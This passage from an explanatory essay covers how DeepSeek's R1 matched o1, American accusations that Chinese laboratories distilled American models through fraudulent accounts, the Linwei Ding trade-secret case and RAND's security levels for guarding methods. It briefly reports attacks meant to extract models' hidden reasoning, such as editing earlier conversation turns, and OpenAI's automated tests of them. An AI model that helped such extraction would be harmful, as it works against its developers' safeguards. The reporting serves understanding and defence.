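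Training R1 from V3 took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's final run. For a company that already had a strong base model, not knowing the method was a much bigger obstacle than the cost of using it. This supports the bottleneck claim, but only for the few companies that had such a model, because everyone else still had to pay for pretraining.

### Three explanations of the speed

Rivals may have moved fast because the announcement had shown them where to look, which would be an example of the "four-minute mile" effect. In May 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy did it 46 days later. Landy already knew how to run a mile, so if Bannister's success helped him, it did so by changing what he believed. But Landy had already come within about two seconds of four minutes, so he might soon have succeeded anyway.

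The same doubt applies to o1, because much of the idea was already in print. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the new models as an extension of a trick published in May 2022, asking a model to "think step by step". According to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many laboratories had seen it as a "holy grail" to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. *o1* (2024), an online guide to the model, recounts that a month before o1 came out, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley reported that a small model with more time to think could beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model sometimes solved. DeepSeek had itself published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced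 o1. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

Much of the method was already public, and researchers had rewarded language models for checkable answers for years, with poor results. GRPO's formula suggests why. A group of answers helps the network learn only if it includes both right and wrong ones. V3-Base solved 15.6 per cent of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. If all the problems were equally hard, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer 93 per cent of the time. For a network that solves 1 per cent, that would happen only 15 per cent of the time, and most of the computing would be wasted. So the method probably had to wait for better base models. Several companies got such models at around the same time, which would have produced a cluster of reasoning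 models in late 2024 and early 2025 even if OpenAI had said nothing.

The third explanation is that R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied this to Nature's referees. They said that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train V3-Base contained text written by those models. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check. But one referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said that other laboratories had since tried DeepSeek's method and that it seemed good enough to work without OpenAI's outputs. Copying may have saved DeepSeek some effort, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

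That leaves the announcement and the literature, whose effects are hard to separate. The literature explains how DeepSeek could succeed so quickly. The announcement more likely affected how much DeepSeek was willing to commit to one approach among many. In the earlier inequality, the charts raised *p*, the chance that the thing could work at all. They also raised *q*, the rival's chance of success, because they named reinforcement learning as the method. If DeepSeek began the work before September 2024, the announcement can't have prompted it, though it may still have led DeepSeek to assign more people and chips to the project.

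### AlphaFold 2

An earlier case in biology shows more clearly how much difference withholding details makes. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, but described the design only in outline. Within seven months, academic researchers had built their own version, RoseTTAFold.

The RoseTTAFold team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins, used a mechanism called attention to find the relevant parts, and was trained as a single network to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. They did not know its exact architecture, which errors its training penalized, or DeepMind's other training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape fits the real one, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart, compared with 90.2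 for AlphaFold 2. It was trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute.

A group of academics could afford that, so money cannot have been the main obstacle. The outline got them most of the way, and the details that DeepMind withheld probably account for much of the remaining ten points. It is unknown how long those details would have stayed secret, because DeepMind and the academics published their full methods on the same day in July 2021.

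DeepSeek got closer to o1 than the academics got to AlphaFold 2, and in less time. It had a larger staff and far more chips, but what it had to work out was also simpler. *DeepSeek-R1* credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewarding only final answers makes long chains of thought appear. That insight fits in one sentence, but the paper also contains many details, such as the right limit for the clip function, which DeepSeek set at *ε* = 10 for R1 because a low value hurt performance. Readers of the paper could skip the search for such settings. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature's news team, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

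### Brundage's reading and the replies to it

Brundage takes R1 as further evidence that skill and scale are enough and that no secret can protect an American monopoly. R1 supports his view on secrecy. OpenAI had hidden both how it trained o1 and the model's reasoning, but this gained it a few months at most. DeepSeek also didn't need to hire people who had worked on o1. Xu says that its staff trained almost entirely at Chinese universities, and that experience matters much less in AI than in chipmaking, where one or two veterans from a leading company can help a lagging one catch up.

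But Xu also warns against generalizing from DeepSeek. The company had a hedge fund to pay its bills, no pressure to earn money, and researchers who could test an idea at once instead of waiting two weeks for chips. Other Chinese companies with more money had achieved less. This is a reason to doubt that skill is as widespread as Brundage's argument requires.

Epoch AI, writing more than a year after Brundage, doubts that followers can keep up by copying. It regards reasoning as an exception, because few other innovations have improved efficiency as much, and notes that a company with abundant compute invented it. It adds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

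OpenAI's charts suggest another reason R1 could catch up so easily. They plot compute on a logarithmic scale, and each equal gain in score requires several times more compute than the last, so early gains are cheap. DeepSeek's reasoning step used $294,000 worth of chip time. At the same rent, a run a hundred times as large would cost $29 million, and one a thousand times as large $294 million. Brundage notes that reasoning models also need a lot of compute for every answer, and he suspects this is why DeepSeek struggled to serve the millions of people who wanted to try R1.

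## Learning from a rival's outputs: the distillation dispute of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could hide how it trained o1 and the model's raw chains of thought, but it had to show customers the answers they were paying for. Each answer from a strong model is also an example of how to do a task well, which a competitor can use to train its own model. American AI companies accuse Chinese rivals of violating their terms of service by collecting millions of these examples. If this is how the rivals keep up, guarding the training methods won't hold them back, because a developer can imitate a model without knowing how it was made.

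### How one model learns from another's answers

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told American senators on 22 April that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said AI companies now routinely use it on their own models. Google, for example, distills larger models to make its small, fast Gemini Flash models.

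A developer that wants to learn from a competitor's model first chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and prepares many tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. It filters out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. The developer can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, to write practice problems or grade the student's answers.

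A company that distills its own model has an advantage over an outsider. It can see the probability *p* that the teacher gives to every possible next token *w*, and it trains the student's probabilities *q* to match by minimizing

−Σ *p*(*w*) × log *q*(*w*),

summed over all tokens. A customer usually sees only the token that the teacher actually wrote, and can only minimize −log *q* for that one token. Suppose the teacher gives "rose" a probability of 0.6, "climbed" 0.3 and "jumped" 0.1. The company's student gets all three numbers at once. The customer's student sees "rose", and would need many samples to discover that "climbed" was half as likely. Averaged over many samples the two formulas agree, so text can teach a student the same thing, but it takes more text.

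The student acquires the teacher's behavior on tasks like those in the examples, but not its weights. The student's developer learns little about the teacher's architecture or about how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run, and still needs a pretrained network to serve as the student. Toner therefore told the senators that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation, but that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of the work, mainly by supplying training data.

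Distillation causes a different kind of loss from the leaks in the earlier cases. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union knowledge, but it still had to pay for the factories. A company that distills gets some of what the leader's chips and staff produced, without learning how they produced it. Because distillation saves resources, its success would support the view that resources are what followers lack.

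### The accusations

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025 (Newsday). In a February 2026 letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI said it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American laboratories (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

Anthropic published the most detailed figures of that month on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

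| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a judge for reinforcement learning, having it grade answers against a marking scheme, and also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

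The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memorandum to government departments, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He named no company. Asia Times quotes him conceding that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he worried such models could look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

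The alleged number of exchanges grew during the year. Anthropic told two senators in a letter on 10 June that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distillation. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary on the news aggregator ClawBeat, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, about nine times the February total for all three laboratories. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

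The broadest charge came from three American security agencies on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies developed models.

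The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek later issued updated versions under the same names, and the agencies may have meant those. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which predate both DeepSeek models, but neither was a reasoning model, and the agencies don't list o1. So the advisory gives little reason to think that DeepSeek matched o1 by copying its reasoning.

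### The replies, and what outsiders can check

Chinese officials defend the practice. When American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited in a Reuters report that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing warned in September of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. A Fudan University analysis (2026) attributes the American measures to unease over China's progress, especially in open-source models.

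DeepSeek's most specific reply is still its denial to Nature's referees, which is older than Anthropic's figures and covers only R1.

American companies have also trained on material whose owners objected. Fortune (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This may weaken the moral case against the Chinese companies, but it has no bearing on whether they did what Anthropic says.

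Outsiders mostly have to take the accusers' word on that question. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Its post summarizes this evidence but does not include the underlying records. Just Security points out that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the companies that say they are the victims.

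Distillation itself is easier to confirm. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that researchers and companies described it openly. In a November 2024 paper, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Such documents don't show who used fraudulent accounts, or how much any company's best model owes to a competitor.

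A model trained on another model's text can also pick up its style. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that, by this measure, DeepSeek appears to have switched from training on text by OpenAI's models to text by Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much to conclude from this, partly because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

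### What distillation saves

The best public evidence on the value of distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1 model and published the results. Epoch AI compares the models by the number of weights each uses for a single token.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
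|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored within about ten points of R1 on every test, and its file is about a twentieth the size of R1's. R1 has 671 billion weights in total.

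This took very little data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, as a rule of thumb, so one pass through the data for the largest student takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. That is roughly one five-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for training R1. But the comparison leaves out most of the computation behind the student, because Alibaba had already pretrained it.

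Epoch AI describes these students as distilled in the strict sense, with access to R1's full probabilities. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the data as 800,000 examples of text. If the students learned from text alone, the experiment is more relevant to the dispute, since text is what a customer can buy.

MiniMax may have collected far more data than DeepSeek did. Epoch AI estimates 100 billion tokens, based on at least 10 million exchanges and the researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion that each might contain 10,000 tokens. Lambert thought that this much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The same assumption gives only 1.5 billion tokens for the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic described, less than half of what the Qwen students needed. Even 100 billion tokens is under 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, which is too little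 to replace pretraining.

The amount of compute that distillation saves varies widely by test. The distilled Qwen models matched other models' scores on GPQA with several times less pretraining compute, and on MATH with several orders of magnitude less. Epoch AI distrusts such a large difference between tests and looks for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. In blind comparisons, people preferred OpenAI's full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, which Epoch AI counts as a distilled model, only about 56 per cent of the time.

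Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, the gap in effective compute shrinks to a factor of 3.3. If it makes it go six times as far, the gap shrinks to 1.7. This assumes that the leader gains nothing from distillation. Leaders do distill their own models, but they have no stronger competitor to learn from.

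Small student models lose the most in distillation. The smallest Qwen student scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25, although it still solved most of the easier problems in MATH. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models can score better on popular tests than their general ability would suggest, and they are often weak at recalling facts.

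A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that a model that works through long tasks, such as repairing a large program, has to learn from its own trial and error, and that a collection of another model's successful attempts can't fully replace this. Epoch AI agrees that followers probably still need to build practice environments and run the training themselves.

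OpenAI has tested how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's hidden reasoning. It published the results on 20 November 2026, according to a Spanish press account, OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries that ordinary users get. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of compute OpenAI tried, and the other copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of skills useful for cyberattacks. But the result suggests that a rival with only answers and summaries can get much of the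 benefit if it can carry out the further training.

### One cause among several

By one estimate, Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Distillation is an obvious possible explanation for the short lag.

Toner considers distillation one cause, and probably not the main one. She told the senators that strong evidence shows Chinese companies distill American models, and that doing so clearly helps them. But she thought several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important, including the theft of files and the movement of staff. She said that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that basing policy on the opposite assumption would be a mistake. She also acknowledged that the public evidence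 doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

The security agencies reached a much stronger conclusion a few months later, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company may send a competitor millions of questions because the answers are cheap and useful, without depending on them. Measuring the dependence would require comparing a model with another that the same company had trained without the competitor's answers, which nobody outside the companies can do. The agencies may have secret evidence, but their published figures don't include this comparison. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the agencies' and Anthropic's disclosures.

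Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company supports export controls on chips, which are harder to defend if Chinese developers are progressing rapidly through their own ingenuity. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so in its view the campaigns strengthen the case for the controls. Reuters draws nearly the opposite inference, that distillation could make the controls less effective by letting Chinese developers build on American models.

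Toner's account fits the history of R1 better, because DeepSeek's method seems to work without OpenAI's outputs. Distillation also can't put a follower ahead. The follower has to wait until the leader sells access to a new model, then collect its answers and train on them, while the leader works on the next one.

### Countermeasures and their effect

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. The sellers say the accused companies broke the terms of service, which would be a breach of contract. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation either. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, judges that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets probably can't stop campaigns on this scale.

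On 15 April 2026, two congressmen introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* to fill the gap. A House committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News (2026). The bill would require the administration to identify within 180 days who is running such campaigns, publish a list of them, and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to foreign organizations. It would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their property. Just Security defends this discretion on the grounds that a threat the president can withdraw gives him something to bargain with. After the committee vote, the bill still needed the approval of both houses. In July, the Center for Data Innovation urged changes to keep the bill from discouraging legitimate research.

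The administration has mostly issued warnings. Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

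The AI companies have done more. In February Anthropic announced systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on new accounts, and work on making its models' outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. In October it limited customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which people had used to extract the models' reasoning. OpenAI says it acts every week against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts, some of which it attributes to DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot.

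OpenAI has also tested one of its defenses by running automated attacks that tried to recover the hidden reasoning from an earlier request. The attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented on 17 November. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they cover only the hidden reasoning. A competitor can still train on the visible answers, and Martindale notes that it may be able to buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to prevent.

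Toner warned that many stricter defenses would also flag honest customers, and that measures aimed only at distillation could draw effort away from more serious threats, such as the theft of weights. She wanted companies to share more information about suspicious activity. Their lawyers have been advising caution because competitors who share information risk breaking antitrust law, so she asked the Justice Department to say clearly what it allows.

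The first report that safeguards against distillation had slowed a Chinese company came on 26 November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because the safeguards had become more effective. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. On 23 November it had released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion weights and claims can match models three or four times as large.

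If the anonymous source is right, Z.AI had relied on outputs from American models to train its best model, and losing some of them set the company back by weeks. Losing all of them might cause a longer delay. The same source expected new American limits on computing power abroad to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. People familiar with Moonshot's plans say the company expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

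## Theft, job moves and the cost of guarding methods

A company that distills a competitor's model learns little about how the competitor built it. To learn that, it needs the competitor's code, documents or people. Spies supplied the documents in the 1940s, and American officials fear that the same is happening in AI. In the best-documented case, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets.

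### The Ding case

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centers where it trains AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied internal documents to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* reports that more than 2,000 pages contained trade secrets. Those pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. As far as the public record shows, Ding took no model weights or recipe for training a model.

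The Wire China, a business magazine, covered the trial. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing startup, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He resigned from Rongshu the following April and set up his own company, Zhisuan, that autumn, while still working at Google. At an investors' event in Beijing he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. In his slides he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Somebody told Google about the presentation, and the FBI searched his house in January 2024, the day before he planned to fly back to Beijing.

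The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Much of the evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023, months after Ding had finished copying the files, and Chhabria didn't think it showed what Ding had intended earlier. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage charges reinstated, according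 to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an investment agreement with MiraclePlus in November 2023, but that doesn't show that MiraclePlus paid any money.

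Nobody has shown that the files helped anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed them on, or even that he opened them after the upload. According to the defense memorandum summarized in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the judge found that he never used them to build a product and seemed unable to get his company running. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The nearest thing to a transfer was a video Ding shared with MiraclePlus, in which he explained a product that prosecutors alleged was Google's.

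Zhisuan also had little money. An early pitch was for $5 million to $8 million. At $25,000 a chip, the price assumed earlier for DeepSeek's, $8 million buys 320 chips, while a platform of 10,000 costs $250 million. Ding meant to sell software to customers with their own chips, so his customers would have to pay for the chips, not his company. One venture firm that turned the project down wanted far more detail about how it would work.

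The case therefore provides little evidence of what the documents would have been worth to a large Chinese company with chips and engineers. It is also a poor guide to how often such thefts succeed, because Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's technology on a public stage, and a more discreet thief would be less likely to end up in court.

### Changing jobs

AI companies legally learn much of what they know about each other's methods from new employees. A prosecutor told Ding's jury that leaving Google to start a company in China is not a crime, and that his crime was taking technology that belonged to Google. Ding had made a similar distinction in 2022, when Rongshu's chairman asked him whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

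American law lets people use their general skill for a new employer, but it can protect a specific trade secret even when the employee has only memorized it. In practice it is hard to prove where skill ends and the secret begins. The owner must also show that the information was secret, that the owner took steps to protect it, and that it was valuable because it was secret. Ding's lawyers disputed this for all 105 documents that the government called trade secrets. A laboratory that lets its methods circulate freely may struggle to claim them as trade secrets later.

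Suing the new employer is even harder. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. In it, xAI accused former employees of taking files but did not allege facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them or used what they took.

The Wall Street trading firms that Aschenbrenner holds up as a model commonly pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months, by which time a trading idea may be worthless. AI companies in California lack this option because the state refuses to enforce most agreements of this kind. But even trading firms can't count on the criminal courts. *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets* (Brush, 2026) reports that in December a Manhattan jury quickly acquitted a trader whom prosecutors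 had accused of stealing code from his former employer.

How much of their knowledge a person can use at a new company depends on what they know. From 2021 to early 2022 a recruiter introduced Ding to six Chinese companies, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips. After a later interview, another company said that Google builds most of its infrastructure itself, so its employees may not adapt well elsewhere. Part of Ding's tacit knowledge concerned tools that only Google had. A method such as DeepSeek's GRPO is easier to transfer because it works on anyone's chips. *Situational Awareness* warns that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to an American researcher who knows all the important methods.

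Chinese researchers who work in the United States can also choose to go home. Ding came in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021. Two years later he applied to a talent plan in Shanghai, one of the Chinese government programs that fund people with technical skills. The FBI warns that these programs encourage theft, but researchers break no law if they take home only their skills.

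American suspicion can also drive people out. The aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen, who had studied in the United States, left during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s and helped China develop its first satellite and first intercontinental missile. One of Ding's employees compared their own situation to Qian's in a chat message. But returning researchers are only one source of Chinese expertise. DeepSeek's staff trained almost entirely at Chinese universities, so R1 would probably have appeared even if every Chinese researcher in America had stayed there.

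### What makes a method hard to guard

A laboratory that can't rely on the courts has to prevent leaks itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes what that would take. The study, written for RAND, an American research institute, covers techniques and design know-how but not model weights, which an earlier RAND report covered.

The researchers consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half separately. The experts went through a long list of threats and judged whether attackers of different strengths could carry out each one and whether defenses would stop them. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, looked for gaps between attack and defense, and adjusted their security levels accordingly. The final list has 44 threats, six of them specific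 to methods. It is based on the opinions of a small group of experts, since nobody has good data on how often methods leak. Each company still has to decide which methods are worth guarding.

Four properties determine how well a laboratory can protect a method:

- **Complexity and size.** A trick that fits in a few sentences is easier to pass on than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
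- **Access.** The more employees need the method for their work, the more places it can leak from.
- **Medium and location.** A method may exist in code, in a slideshow for managers, in the weights of a model, or only in somebody's memory, and each calls for its own protection.
- **Observability.** Customers could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering. They could not see which rewards OpenAI had used to train it.

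Two more properties affect how much a method is worth to a thief. Transferability is how easily it works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

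Researchers found no strong link between a method's value and how hard it is to steal. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough for one researcher to explain to another at a party.

A model's weights take up much more space than a description of how it was trained. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. A company can keep such a file on a few servers and limit how much data leaves them. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing the whole file would take almost two years. A page describing a new training method takes up about three kilobytes, so it could be sent out more than 300,000 times a day under the same limit. The company can't keep the page on a few servers either, because its researchers have to discuss the method to improve it.

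Someone who steals a training recipe still needs chips, data and engineers to make a model with it, but can reuse the recipe for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more valuable than any single model, though only to a capable developer.

### The five security levels

RAND matches each of its five levels to an attacker of a given strength. The higher levels include everything in the lower ones.

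| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their assumed resources | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Little, mostly ordinary good practice |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider's access | Noticeable: sorting documents by sensitivity, separate networks, programs to watch for insiders |
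| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Heavy: strict separation of teams, much closer vetting |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Heaviest, probably with government help |

Levels 1 and 2 resemble what most leading AI companies may already do. At level 3, people start to notice the restrictions. A researcher who wants to know why another team's experiment failed might have to ask permission to read its notes. RAND still expects an ordinary company to be able to reach level 3.

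Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory operates. Measures at this end of the scale include sealed-off facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, background checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these may be impossible without the government. RAND also promises less for Level 5 than for the other levels, saying only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most such operations.

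Guarding methods at these levels disrupts work more than guarding weights does, because nearly all researchers need to talk about methods, while most employees never need to handle the weights file. A laboratory might therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### One training recipe in three forms

To keep the recipe for R1 secret, DeepSeek would have had to guard the training code, an internal document like the paper it published, and the memories of the people who did the work. RAND deliberately doesn't match protective measures to types of method, because most methods exist in several forms at once and such a list would give false confidence. For a single recipe, however, we can see roughly what each measure does.

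| Form | What it contains | Measures that protect it | What they leave exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Every setting, in a form that runs | Access only for those who run it, a separate network, checks on outside software | The idea, which a programmer can describe from memory |
| Document | The reasons for each choice and the results | Classification, lists of permitted readers | What the readers remember |
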